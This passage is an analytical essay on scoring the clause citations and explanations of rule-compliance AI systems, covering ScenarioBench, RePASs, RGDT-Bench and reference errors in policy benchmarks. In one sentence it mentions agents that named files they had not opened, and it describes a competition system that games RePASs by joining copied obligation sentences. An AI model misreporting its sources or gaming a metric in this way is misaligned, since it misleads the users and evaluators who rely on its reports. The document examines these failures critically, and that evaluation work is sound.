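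So either the definition of coverage is right and the diagnosis is wrong, or the diagnosis may be right and the reported coverage doesn't follow its definition. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which, because the results tables don't include recall, which would show directly how many relevant clauses the search found.

The same doubt affects the main result. Across the 16 scenarios, completeness and coverage both rose from 0.541 to 1.000. If coverage follows its definition and *P* matches the reference trace in each scenario, completeness cannot exceed coverage in any scenario. Equal averages then mean that the two were equal in every scenario. The traces would have omitted nothing that the search had found, and reflection must have worked by finding more clauses. Atf and Lewis say instead that reflection turned evidence the system already had into complete traces.

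Their timings don't resolve the question either. With reflection, search time fell from 3.8 to 3.0 milliseconds, which they think may be due to a cached index or a narrower second query. The time spent writing and running SQL rose from 2.2 to 4.0 milliseconds, and they suggest that a new template or a retry made fuller grounding possible. But the SQL results were already perfect before reflection, and a clause that only the SQL query returned would not count as retrieved, so it isn't clear how repeating a correct query would complete a trace.

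An operator who wanted to copy the improvement would need to know which account is right. Publishing each scenario's list of retrieved IDs before and after reflection would show which.

### The difficulty index

Atf and Lewis combine several measures into a Scenario Difficulty Index, or SDI:

*SDI = 0.5 × (1 − accuracy) + 0.3 × (1 − T) + 0.2 × (1 − nDCG@k)*

*T* is the overall trace score, and the weights are the paper's defaults. Each term grows as the system does worse, so a scenario counts as difficult if the system decides it wrongly, explains it badly or ranks its clauses poorly. The index therefore measures one system's failures on a scenario. A system with a poor search would make every scenario look hard, so measuring the difficulty of the scenarios themselves would require averaging over several systems.

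The last term scores the ranking of the retrieved clauses. *Predictive AI with External Knowledge Infusion* (2025), a paper on stock-market prediction, gives the usual formula for nDCG, which stands for normalized discounted cumulative gain:

*DCG@k = Σ relᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k*

*nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ (DCG@k of the ideal ranking)*

Here *relᵢ* is the relevance of the item at rank *i*. Suppose each of the email's three reference clauses has a relevance of 1, and the search ranks UNSUB first and TRX-EXCEPT second but misses IDENT. Then DCG is 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. An ideal ranking would have all three clauses at the top, with a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so nDCG is 1.631 ÷ 2.131 ≈ 0.765.

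With a correct decision and an overall trace score of 0.889, the index for the email is

*0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.111 + 0.2 × 0.235 ≈ 0.080*

The missing clause lowers both scores here: the ranking score directly, and the trace score through the limit on completeness. If the search had found IDENT in third place and the trace had omitted it, the index would be only 0.033.

#### Whether rank matters

Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, argues that nDCG is the wrong measure for retrieval-augmented generation. nDCG assumes a person who reads down a list and may stop early, but a language model receives all the passages at once. He argues that retrieval should instead be judged by whether the top *k* passages contain the decisive evidence.

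The two views can conflict in the email example. The search above misses IDENT but has an nDCG of 0.765. Another search that finds all three clauses but ranks them eighth, ninth and tenth has an nDCG of only 0.425. Yet under the grounding rule, the second search allows a complete trace, while the first limits completeness to 2/3. The share of reference clauses retrieved is the better guide for a system that reads all ten clauses. Rank would matter more for a system that reads only the first few or gives them more weight.

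#### A penalty for slowness that works backwards

The second index, SDI-R, is meant to account for time:

*SDI-R = SDI × (1 − 0.3ρ), where ρ = (L − L_base) ÷ L_base*

*L* is the time the system takes, and *L_base* is the time a baseline version without reflection takes. Atf and Lewis expect hybrid search to have a higher effective difficulty than keyword search because it takes longer to get the same result, but the formula gives it a lower one. With keyword search as the baseline, ρ for hybrid search is (17.6 − 8.2) ÷ 8.2 ≈ 1.15. Multiplying 0.080 by 1 − 0.3 × 1.15 gives an effective difficulty of about 0.053.

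The table compares the formula with two possible fixes on the same email. The first fix changes the minus sign to a plus. The second keeps the minus sign but replaces SDI with a quality score, 1 − SDI.

| Time (ms) | SDI-R as written (lower means easier) | With a plus sign (lower means easier) | Applied to quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.920 |
| 17.6 | 0.053 | 0.108 | 0.603 |
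| 41.0 | −0.016 | 0.177 | −0.184 |

As written, the index becomes negative once a system takes more than about 4.3 times as long as the baseline. Time also has no effect on the score of a perfect result, because an SDI of 0 stays at 0 whatever the multiplier. The plus sign corrects the direction but not the problem with perfect results. Applying the discount to quality corrects both, although the score can still become negative for very slow systems.

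The paper's reported values suggest that it may have used a quality score instead of the difficulty score its printed formula defines. The paper says that reflection raises SDI by completing traces, but under the formula a more complete trace lowers SDI. It also reports that one scenario's score fell from 0.755 to 0.642 after the adjustment for time. All 16 decisions were correct, so the first term of SDI should be zero. The other two terms can add up to at most 0.5 when order is measured from 0 to 1, and to less than 0.6 even when tau is negative. The formula therefore cannot produce a score of 0.755, though a quality score could be that high.

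On that reading, the drop to 0.642 is a sensible penalty for a run that took about 50% longer than its baseline. The name "difficulty index" would then be misleading, and anyone who computed SDI from the printed formula would rank the scenarios in reverse order.

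## The reference an explanation is scored against

Completeness and the strict hallucination rate are only as reliable as the reference answers they use. If a reference answer contains an error or lists only one of several good explanations, a sound trace can score badly.

### Where references come from

A rule engine like ScenarioBench's produces consistent references with little effort. Atf and Lewis give theirs a fixed tie-breaking rule, so it returns the same result on every run. But if a clause is mistranslated, the engine can be wrong in every case that depends on it. And when two traces explain a decision equally well, the tie-breaking rule always keeps the same one, and the reference doesn't show that there was another.

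Experts can read a clause in context and notice when an outcome makes no sense, but their time is expensive, so they often check references that software has produced. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, built the dataset ObliQA this way. It has 27,869 questions about the financial rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, an international financial centre. The language model GPT-4 wrote the questions from selected rulebook passages. A smaller model then discarded passages that didn't fit their question, and the rest became the reference.

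Experts from the regulator reviewed 991 of the questions, with 1,847 attached passages. They judged 87% of the passages relevant, 9% relevant but indirect, and most of the rest irrelevant. But where GPT-4 had been given two passages to write from, they judged only 69% of the attached passages relevant.

The experts saw only passages already attached to a question, so they could catch a wrong passage but not a missing one. Missing passages seem to be common. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) trained a search model on ObliQA and report that a passage close in meaning to the reference passage is often a second valid answer. An evaluator who treats the reference as complete will count a citation of that second passage as an error.

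### Minimal witnesses

Database researchers have a precise way to describe alternative explanations for why a row appears in a query result. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) uses sets of records called witnesses, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines a *witness* as a set of records sufficient to put the row in the result. The whole database is always a witness (*Default-all is dangerous!*, 2011), so sufficiency alone is a poor standard for an explanation. A witness is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is also a witness.

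Cheney and colleagues give the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns BayTours, which has one boat tour to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. The agency's own record and either tour record are enough to produce that row, so the row has two minimal witnesses:

- {BayTours, Santa Cruz boat tour}
- {BayTours, Monterey boat tour}

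All three records together also form a witness, but not a minimal one.

For a rule-based decision, the clauses replace the records and the decision replaces the row, while the facts of the case stay fixed. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) extends the database definition to Datalog, a rule language closely related to Prolog. It also observes that the same set of records can support several different proofs, which matters for scoring traces. A minimal witness therefore establishes which clauses are enough, but does not necessarily determine the order in which a system should apply them.

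### An email that breaks two rules

Suppose a company sends a promotional email to someone who has given express consent, but the email has no unsubscribe link and doesn't identify its sender. Either fault alone is enough for "safe-rewrite". Leaving exceptions aside for now, the decision has two minimal witnesses, {UNSUB} and {IDENT}.

Suppose also that the reference engine breaks ties alphabetically, so it keeps {IDENT}, and that the closure adds only exceptions and precedence rules. Three defensible traces then get very different scores.

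| Clauses cited | Completeness | Correctness | Strict hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDENT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UNSUB | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IDENT, UNSUB | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A system that cites only the unsubscribe clause gets the same scores as one that cites an invented clause. The trace that cites both clauses is the most useful to the marketing team, but it scores worse than the trace that omits a fault.

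A fairer evaluator would compare the trace with every minimal witness and keep the best match. If the witnesses are *W₁, …, Wₘ* and *C* is the set of cited clauses, then

*completeness = the largest value of n(C ∩ Wᵢ) ÷ n(Wᵢ)*

Each of the three traces now has a completeness of 1. For correctness and hallucination, the evaluator can accept a clause from any of the witnesses. Zhao and colleagues' RGDT-Bench also allows alternative warrants.

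Listing every witness can become impractical. If a decision needs five conditions and any of three clauses can establish each one, there are 3⁵ = 243 minimal witnesses. In that case it is easier to check, for each condition, whether the trace cites at least one clause that establishes it.

Even under the best-match score, a trace that mentions only the missing name gets full marks. A marketing team that relies on that trace will repair one fault and leave the other. To change the verdict, the team must repair at least one fault in every minimal witness, which here means both faults. Likewise, on the travel website, BayTours leaves the result only if someone deletes the agency's record or both boat tours. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a trace should justify the verdict, which takes only one minimal witness, or list the necessary repairs, which means covering every minimal witness.

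ScenarioBench's own reference for the "Upgrade today!" email may not be minimal in this sense. Atf and Lewis call its three clauses a minimal witness, but if the engine would still return "safe-rewrite" without IDENT, the verdict doesn't need that clause. IDENT may still belong in a good explanation as a record that the system checked for a sender, which is a reason to include it in the reference even if the reference is then not minimal.

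### Why exceptions need a closure

Adding records to the database can never remove BayTours from the result of the query for boat tours, so a sufficient set of records stays sufficient as more are added. When rules have exceptions, a set of clauses that was sufficient can stop being sufficient once another clause is added.

Suppose a baker emails her brother an offer on cakes without an unsubscribe link. An engine with only the clause UNSUB returns "safe-rewrite". If the operator adds FAMILY, the exception for messages between relatives, the engine returns "allow". {UNSUB} is therefore sufficient for "safe-rewrite" on its own, but not when the engine also has the uncited clause FAMILY.

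A stricter definition deals with this. Let *D* be the whole database and *d* the decision. A set *W* is a witness only if

*decision(S) = d for every set S with W ⊆ S ⊆ D*

In other words, adding any other clauses from the database must leave the decision unchanged. {UNSUB} fails this test for the baker's email but passes it for the same offer sent to a customer, because the family exception doesn't apply to a customer.

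A reader who sees only "UNSUB: violated" can't tell these two emails apart, because nothing in the trace shows whether the system considered the exception. The reference closure therefore lets a system cite FAMILY as "not applicable" without a penalty. But completeness doesn't count clauses that appear only in the closure, so leaving out the exception lowers a system's completeness score only if the reference trace lists it.

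The evaluator also has to decide how far the closure extends. The exception for transactional messages lifts only the consent requirement, so a strict evaluator might exclude it from a case about a missing link, while a cautious one would include it because a reader might think it applies. A wide closure lets an explanation cite unnecessary clauses without penalty, but a narrow one penalizes an explanation for citing a clause to prevent a misunderstanding.

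The minimal witness is useless as a reference for some decisions to allow an email, because many engines permit whatever no clause forbids. If an email complies with every clause, such an engine returns "allow" even with no clauses loaded. The minimal witness is then the empty set, which makes completeness 0 ÷ 0. For these cases the evaluator has to list the duties that the email satisfies, although none of them is necessary in the technical sense.

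### An audit of nine benchmarks

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) partly measures how often published references are wrong. It examines nine public benchmarks in which a system applies a written policy to a case. Xiao and Cai traced reference answers back to their source texts, reran the reference programs, searched for records with identical inputs but different answers, and submitted made-up answers to the scoring programs. The table gives one fault from each benchmark.

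| Benchmark | Task | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| RuleArena | Apply tax forms, airline baggage fees or basketball trading rules | The tax program can produce a negative amount on a line where the form requires zero |
| OpenExempt | Work out which property a debtor can protect from creditors | Some stated maximum amounts are lower than the amounts in the final answers |
| LegalBench (SARA tax cases) | Calculate a tax bill or judge a claim about one | The scorer deletes decimal points |
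| DeonticBench | Apply statutes and immigration policy | Some reference programs contain errors but give accepted answers |
| ConditionalQA | Answer from a policy document and state any conditions | The scorer leaves out questions for which a model submitted nothing |
| ShARC | Answer from a rule or ask for a missing fact | Two identical inputs have different reference answers |
| PolicyGuardBench | Judge whether a web agent broke a policy | 279 groups of identical inputs have conflicting labels |
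| WorkArena++ | Schedule requests at most one hour apart | The checker allows gaps of up to 24 hours |
| TheAgentCompany | Tell managers whether their budgets are sufficient | The checker gives full credit to replies that reverse the judgment |

The researchers deliberately chose the benchmarks and many of the cases, so the audit doesn't give an error rate for policy benchmarks in general. They used language models to help read the policies, and no domain expert reviewed the findings. The strongest findings are those anyone can confirm by arithmetic or by running a program.

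#### Errors in the references

The tax fault is of this kind. On one line of the form, the taxpayer must subtract credits from tax and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the subtraction is 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. The reference program carried the −1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387. With the required zero, the taxpayer owes $703. A model that followed the form and answered $703 was marked wrong. Correcting this fault changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

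Running a reference program again doesn't reveal such errors. When Xiao and Cai reran OpenExempt's valuation program, it reproduced every published value, including the inconsistent ones. For an $8,200 car, one reference gives $4,450 as the most a particular exemption can protect, but a later one uses the same exemption to protect the full $8,200. This shows that the references disagree, but not which amount is legally correct. Atf and Lewis's reference engine has the same weakness in principle, because a second run with the same clauses would only confirm that the engine is consistent.

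Correct final answers don't prove that a reference program is sound either. DeonticBench supplies programs in Prolog, and all 618 that the audit ran gave answers that the official scoring rule accepts. Xiao and Cai nevertheless found discrepancies between program and source in 20 of them. In one tax case, Alice may claim a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father Bob, who depends on her. The program omits Alice's exemption but counts Bob twice, because it can prove in two ways that he is a dependent:

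- Correct: (1 for Alice + 1 for Bob) × $2,000 = $4,000
- Program: (0 for Alice + 2 for Bob) × $2,000 = $4,000

The answer key here contains a right decision made on unsound grounds. This doesn't matter when an evaluator compares only tax amounts. But a reference trace built from this program would lack the clause for Alice's own exemption, so a model that correctly cited the clause would lose points.

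#### References that the supplied text can't support

Some answers depend on rules that the model never receives. In one SARA case, the question is whether Alice owes $24,056 on an income of $97,407. The reference answer is yes, but the statute excerpt in the prompt stops just before the tax rates. A model that relied only on the supplied text would have to answer that it can't tell. One that answers correctly has either guessed or remembered the rate, so the scoring rewards behavior that a grounding rule forbids.

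Other policies permit more than one decision. SOP-Bench, which Xiao and Cai examined in addition to the nine, includes a task about faked web traffic. The task's policy makes suspension the default for medium-risk accounts but lets an investigator issue a warning instead. The benchmark records 50 suspensions and 39 warnings for these accounts, and accepts only the recorded decision in each case. A system that always suspends them is marked wrong 39 times, even though it never broke the policy.

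#### Errors in the scoring

A scorer can misgrade answers even when the reference is correct. LegalBench's scorer for tax amounts is meant to accept anything within about 10% of the reference, but it deletes decimal points first. With a reference of $259,487, it parses "$259,487.13" as 25,948,713 and rejects it, and it parses "$2,594.87" as 259,487 and accepts it. It also rejects every answer when the correct tax is zero, as in four of the 96 test cases.

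The fault most relevant to clause citations is in RuleArena's basketball task, where a separate measure checks which rules a response names, much as trace completeness does. The scoring program can recognize 55 rule identifiers, but the reference annotations include nine that are not on its list. These nine occur 54 times, across 46 of the 216 cases. In those cases, a response could cite every relevant rule and still be scored as incomplete. An ID validator like ScenarioBench's could catch the mismatch before scoring.

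#### How corrections changed the results

Xiao and Cai collected responses from three models and scored the same responses before and after each correction. The table gives accepted answers for the first two tasks and the average exact-match score for ConditionalQA.

| Correction | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena tax: restore the zero (of 300) | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
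| SARA amounts: keep decimals, allow zero (of 96) | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA: count missing answers as wrong | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The original scores on the SARA amounts made all three models look hopeless at tax. Correcting the scores also moved Luna from first to last. On RuleArena, the correction narrowed the gap between Haiku and Gemma from 14 cases to four. On ConditionalQA, it had the opposite effect, because the original scorer had dropped 24 of Luna's questions and 53 of Gemma's without reporting it. None of these orderings reliably ranks the models, because each model answered each case only once.

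Even when the reference has been corrected, an answer can match it despite faulty reasoning. In one tax response, Gemma adds five credits and gets 8,841 instead of 7,841. Both sums exceed the tax due, so the line becomes zero either way and the final amount matches the reference.

Faulty references can also mislead a model that is given them as help. OpenExempt gives models some intermediate amounts as solved steps. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and gave each model the original amounts, corrected amounts or none. Haiku answered 50 cases correctly with the original amounts, 68 with the corrected ones and 69 with none. In the same order, Luna answered 66, 68 and 69 correctly, and Gemma answered 65, 64 and 69. The original amounts lowered only Haiku's score substantially, but all three models did best with no amounts supplied. Developers run a similar risk when they give a model reference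 traces as worked examples.

### Scoring without a reference trace

An evaluator can avoid the work of making reference traces, and the errors in them, by comparing each explanation with the passages the system retrieved. Gokhan and colleagues designed RePASs, the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score, to do this for ObliQA. It uses natural language inference models, which estimate how likely one sentence is to entail another, contradict it or do neither.

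RePASs has three components:

- *E*, entailment: for each sentence of the answer, take the highest probability that any passage sentence entails it, then average over the answer's sentences.
- *C*, contradiction: do the same with the probability of contradiction.
- *OC*, obligation coverage: a classifier picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. An obligation counts as covered if some answer sentence matches it with an entailment probability above 0.7. *OC* is the share of obligations covered.

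The formula is

*RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) ÷ 3*

which is simply the average of *E*, 1 − *C* and *OC*. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the retrieved passages contain two obligations, to identify the sender and to include an unsubscribe link. An answer has two sentences with entailment probabilities of 0.96 and 0.84 and contradiction probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50, and it covers only the unsubscribe duty. Then *E* = 0.90, *C* = 0.30 and *OC* = 0.5, so

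*RePASs = (0.90 − 0.30 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.70*

The one-sentence answer "Marketing emails must comply with the applicable rules" might have an entailment of 0.85, a contradiction of 0.02 and no coverage. It would then score (0.85 − 0.02 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.61. The numbers are invented to illustrate how an answer that tells the reader almost nothing can score close to one that is half right.

Coverage here is measured against the obligations in the clauses the search returned. If the search misses the consent clause, an answer that omits the consent duty can still get full coverage. If the search returns an irrelevant clause, an answer that rightly omits it loses coverage. To avoid this, Deußer and colleagues drop weakly matching passages before generation.

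Gokhan and colleagues tested RePASs on answers written by the regulator's experts. The answers scored 0.764 for entailment, 0.334 for contradiction and 1.000 for coverage, giving an overall score of 0.810, which the researchers treat as an indicative upper bound for software. The contradiction score is suspiciously high for experts explaining their own rules, probably because the metric takes the highest probability across all passage sentences. If the inference model wrongly flagged 1% of sentence pairs as contradictions, independently, an answer sentence compared with 40 passage sentences would have a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

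#### Answers made by joining obligations together

A competition soon showed that a system can easily exceed that upper bound. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes three systems entered in a shared task that used RePASs to score answers to 446 hidden questions. The first system ran the metric's own obligation classifier on the retrieved passages and joined the resulting sentences into an answer, without using a language model to write any of the text.

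| Answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations joined together | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Best of several drafts, then revised | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Each obligation rewritten as an answer | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

(Chasandras and colleagues credit the expert figures to Gokhan and colleagues. The difference from 0.810 may reflect another version of that paper.)

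The trick works because a copied sentence is entailed by its original and covers it. The system doesn't use the question after the search. For the promotional email, it would recite the duties to identify the sender and to offer an unsubscribe link, without mentioning which one the email violates. The answer would be perfectly grounded, since every word would come from a retrieved clause, but it would not explain the decision.

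Two other teams scored 0.973 and 0.971. Chasandras and colleagues suspect that systems scoring above the experts exploit the metric in a similar way. They caution that their attack targets RePASs and might not work on other measures.

In the bottom row of the table, GPT-4o mini turned each obligation into an answer to the question, and the score fell from 0.947 to 0.562, below the baseline. Readers would probably prefer those answers, so the metric seems to reward copied wording. The metric also ranks models oddly. In *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido, 2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.57 and the newer GPT-4o mini only 0.44, mostly because its entailment score was lower.

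#### Models that saw no rulebook text

Deußer and colleagues ran a control to test whether a metric measures grounding. They gave two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Teuken-7B, the ObliQA questions without any passages, then scored the answers against the passages that retrieval would have supplied.

| Model | Passages | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
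| Qwen | Retrieved | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken | None | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken | Retrieved | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

Removing the entire rulebook lowered each model's score by only 0.011. But when the researchers read the answers written without passages, they found plausible prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

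Vagueness explains most of the result. An answer that doesn't specify a particular provision gives the inference model little to flag as a contradiction. A general remark about compliance also tends to resemble at least one sentence in ten passages of regulation, and one good match is enough for a high entailment score. For Qwen, retrieval raised coverage by 0.132 and entailment by 0.011 but raised contradiction by 0.108. Dividing the net gain of 0.035 by three leaves only about 0.012.

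Deußer and colleagues conclude that only obligation coverage clearly separates the two settings. Qwen's results fit this well, with coverage of 0.301 against 0.169. Teuken's fit less well, because without passages its entailment score fell by 0.108 and its coverage by only 0.085. The runs with retrieval covered 150 questions, while those without passages covered 132 for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, so the exact gap of 0.011 is uncertain. Still, a metric that measured grounding should have produced a far larger gap.

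High coverage doesn't prove that an answer is good either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had the highest RePASs score in the study, 0.735, with a coverage of 0.877. But its contradiction score was also among the highest on ObliQA, at 0.365, and its entailment was only 0.693. It listed nearly every obligation in the passages, along with many statements that no single sentence in the passages supports.

Deußer and colleagues recommend reporting RePASs alongside the score the same model gets when it is given no passages. This control is unnecessary for a clause trace under the grounding rule, because a model that retrieved no clauses is not allowed to cite any.

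## How often correct decisions lack complete grounds

In ScenarioBench, a rule engine decided all 16 synthetic scenarios correctly but at first cited only 54% of the reference clauses on average. In RGDT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues tested language models for the same mismatch, using 452 cases and more than 86,000 responses. Their main measure is the *correct-answer warrant gap*, the share of correct decisions whose warrant (stated support) is incomplete.

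The gap averaged 40.2% across six models, though it varied widely between them. A human check of the labels suggests the true average is closer to 30%.

### Cases and prompts

RGDT-Bench takes its cases from four older datasets. The basketball cases, for example, come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024).

| Track | Cases | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 94 | The answer to a question about a policy document |
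| Contract | 108 | Two to six conditions about a contract |
| Regulation | 132 | One to seven conditions in an administrative rule |
| Transaction | 118 | Whether a proposed basketball deal complies with league rules |

A prompt can take three forms. The plainest gives the model only the relevant facts and the rules that govern them. Another adds passages that look relevant but don't affect the decision. The longest embeds the relevant passages in a long excerpt from the original contract or rule manual. Only the contract and transaction cases come in all three forms, so there are

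*94 + 132 + 3 × (108 + 118) = 904 prompts*

The prompts with misleading passages resemble the output of an imperfect search, but every prompt contains the rules that decide the case. A system that retrieves its own rules can also fail by missing one of them. The gap differs, too, from the correct but ungrounded answers that Elkoussy and Perez counted, in which agents named files they hadn't opened.

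Zhao and colleagues ran six open-weight models, two from each of three families, and no closed frontier models. They collected 16 responses to each prompt from each model, or 86,784 in all. Each response consists of written reasoning and a separate final decision.

The published gaps seem to be based on the 90 cases reserved for testing, which produced 17,280 responses. The failure analysis covers 4,187 correct responses with incomplete warrants, far too few to be the total for the whole collection.

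### How a response gets its label

Labelling takes two steps. First, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the prompt and the written reasoning and lists the claims in the reasoning: which rules the response used, how it judged each condition, what evidence it gave and how it combined the judgments. The model is not given the reference answers or the separately submitted decision, so it can't use them to fill gaps in the reasoning. A clear paraphrase of a rule counts as using it, even without a clause number.

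A program then compares the list with a reference warrant. It makes five checks:

- **Rule use:** the response supports each judgment with the governing rules.
- **Condition:** the response states every required judgment, and each agrees with the reference. "Unresolved" is the right judgment for some conditions.
- **Evidence:** the supplied facts support the judgments.
- **Aggregation:** the response combines all the required judgments as the rules prescribe.
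- **Outcome:** the final decision is correct.

Some cases have several acceptable warrants. For a response *τ* to a case *a*, the label is

*W(τ, a) = ⋁ ⋀ R(ℓ, τ, w)*

where *R(ℓ, τ, w)* is 1 if the response passes check *ℓ* against reference warrant *w*, and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⋀ means that all five checks must pass, and ⋁ means that they must do so for at least one warrant. A response can't pass some checks against one warrant and the rest against another.

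The gap is then

*gap = correct responses with an incomplete warrant ÷ correct responses with a label*

The denominator leaves out responses whose claims GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't extract, which were at most 1% for any model.

The response that rejects a claim because of a missed deadline, despite a valid waiver, passes the outcome check because the claimant also lacks coverage. It fails the condition check because it doesn't assess the waiver or the coverage, and it fails the aggregation check because it has no such assessments to combine. A response that accepts the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage can pass all five checks.

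#### A valid argument with an incomplete warrant

The standard is stricter than logic requires. In one contract case, the model gpt-oss-120B was instructed to answer "negative" if the evidence contradicted at least one of three conditions. It correctly judged one condition satisfied, one unresolved and one contradicted, then answered "negative" and gave the contradicted condition as its reason.

That argument is valid, and the reader can see all three judgments. The program still marked the warrant incomplete because the final step mentioned only one of the three conditions. Zhao and colleagues intend this, since they define completeness as covering all the required grounds, even when fewer would be enough. But their prompts did not consistently ask for full coverage, so some warrants were marked incomplete only because they were brief.

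The standard is lenient about irrelevant rules. A response that uses one can still have a complete warrant if it also includes everything required. Completeness therefore works like recall, and a system could raise its score by mentioning every rule in the prompt.

### The size of the gap

For each model, the table gives "complete warrants" as a percentage of all responses and the gap as a percentage of correct responses.

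| Model | Correct decisions | Complete warrants | Gap | Gap without the aggregation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 10.7 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1 | 26.1 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4 | 47.9 | 36.7 | 32.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7 | 56.3 | 28.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 63.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7 | 66.6 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
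| Average of all six | 69.4 | 45.2 | 40.2 | 35.7 |

More accurate models have smaller gaps, but a quarter of the best model's correct decisions still lack a complete warrant. The smallest DeepSeek model, which was wrong more often than right, raises the mean considerably. The other five models average 32.9%.

Zhao and colleagues removed the aggregation check to find out whether the gap came mainly from responses that didn't spell out their final step. The mean gap fell only from 40.2% to 35.7%, so most incomplete warrants have some other fault. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, changed more: its gap shrank by nearly 30%, compared with 4% for the smallest DeepSeek model. The aggregation check flags both real errors in combining judgments and harmless shortcuts like the one in the contract case, and the published figures don't separate the two.

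#### Where the warrants fail

A response can fail several checks at once, and 35.9% of the incomplete warrants did. Zhao and colleagues therefore report failures in two ways. The first is the percentage of incomplete warrants that fail each check, and these percentages add up to more than 100%. The second gives each response one point and divides it equally among the checks it failed.

| Check | Incomplete warrants that fail it (%) | Share of the points (%) | Points from responses that fail only this check (%) |
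|---|---|---|---|
| Rule use | 44.5 | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| Condition | 32.3 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| Evidence | 33.9 | 25.2 | 20.0 |
| Aggregation | 41.6 | 23.2 | 9.5 |

Failures of rule use contribute most to the incomplete warrants, and they still did when the researchers weighted the four tracks equally or used only the plainest prompts. Almost a third of the incomplete warrants fail only this check. An explanation of the promotional email would fail it by saying "the footer has no link, so the email needs a revision" without mentioning any rule that requires a link. In a system that cites clauses, the equivalent fault is a clause missing from the trace.

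By contrast, responses that left out a required condition almost always failed another check too (385 of 391). The missed-deadline response fits this pattern.

#### Misleading passages and long documents

Misleading passages did surprisingly little harm. For the contract and transaction cases, adding them raised the share of complete warrants by an average of 1.0 percentage point. Long excerpts lowered it by an average of 6.7 points, and the share fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons between a model's results on the two kinds of prompt.

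This result is mildly encouraging for systems that give a model ten retrieved clauses, several of them irrelevant, but it is also a reason not to give the model the whole rulebook. The evidence is only suggestive, because the long excerpts also changed the position and layout of the relevant passages. The misleading passages had also been reviewed to confirm that they couldn't affect the decision, which doesn't happen in live use.

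### How far the labels can be trusted

Human reviewers who could see the reference warrants checked 360 responses and agreed with the automatic label for 84.2% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.687.

The program mistook complete warrants for incomplete ones about three and a half times as often as it made the opposite mistake, which inflates the gap. The reviewers accepted 92.7% of the responses that the program labelled complete (its precision), but the program identified only 78.5% of the responses that they considered complete (its recall).

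A rough correction is possible. Out of 100 correct answers, the program labels an average of 59.8 as complete. If the error rates from the review apply, then

*really complete among these = 59.8 × 0.927 ≈ 55.4*

*all complete warrants = 55.4 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 70.6*

and the mean gap falls from 40.2% to about 29%.

#### Why the correction is rough

The calculation assumes that a "complete" label is as likely to be correct for the test responses as it was in the review. This precision depends on how common complete warrants are, which may differ between the two sets because the reviewers' sample came from predefined groups.

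The standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out, avoids this problem by using specificity, here the share of incomplete warrants that the program labels correctly:

*true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + recall − 1)*

The review's totals imply a specificity of about 92%, which gives a gap of about 27%. However, those totals include wrong answers, whose warrants are incomplete by definition and easy for the program to label, so specificity must be lower among correct answers. If half of the incomplete warrants in the review belonged to wrong answers, specificity among correct answers would be about 83%, and the gap would be about 30%. The published review doesn't give the actual share.

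Using one set of error rates for all six models is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a correction across models assumes that the judge errs in the same way on each. Here, agreement with the reviewers varied by track, from 79.6% for regulation to 97.2% for policy. Applying the first calculation to each model would lower the smallest DeepSeek model's gap from 76.7% to about 72% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 24.8% to about 11%. More than half of the measured gap for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, could therefore be labelling error.

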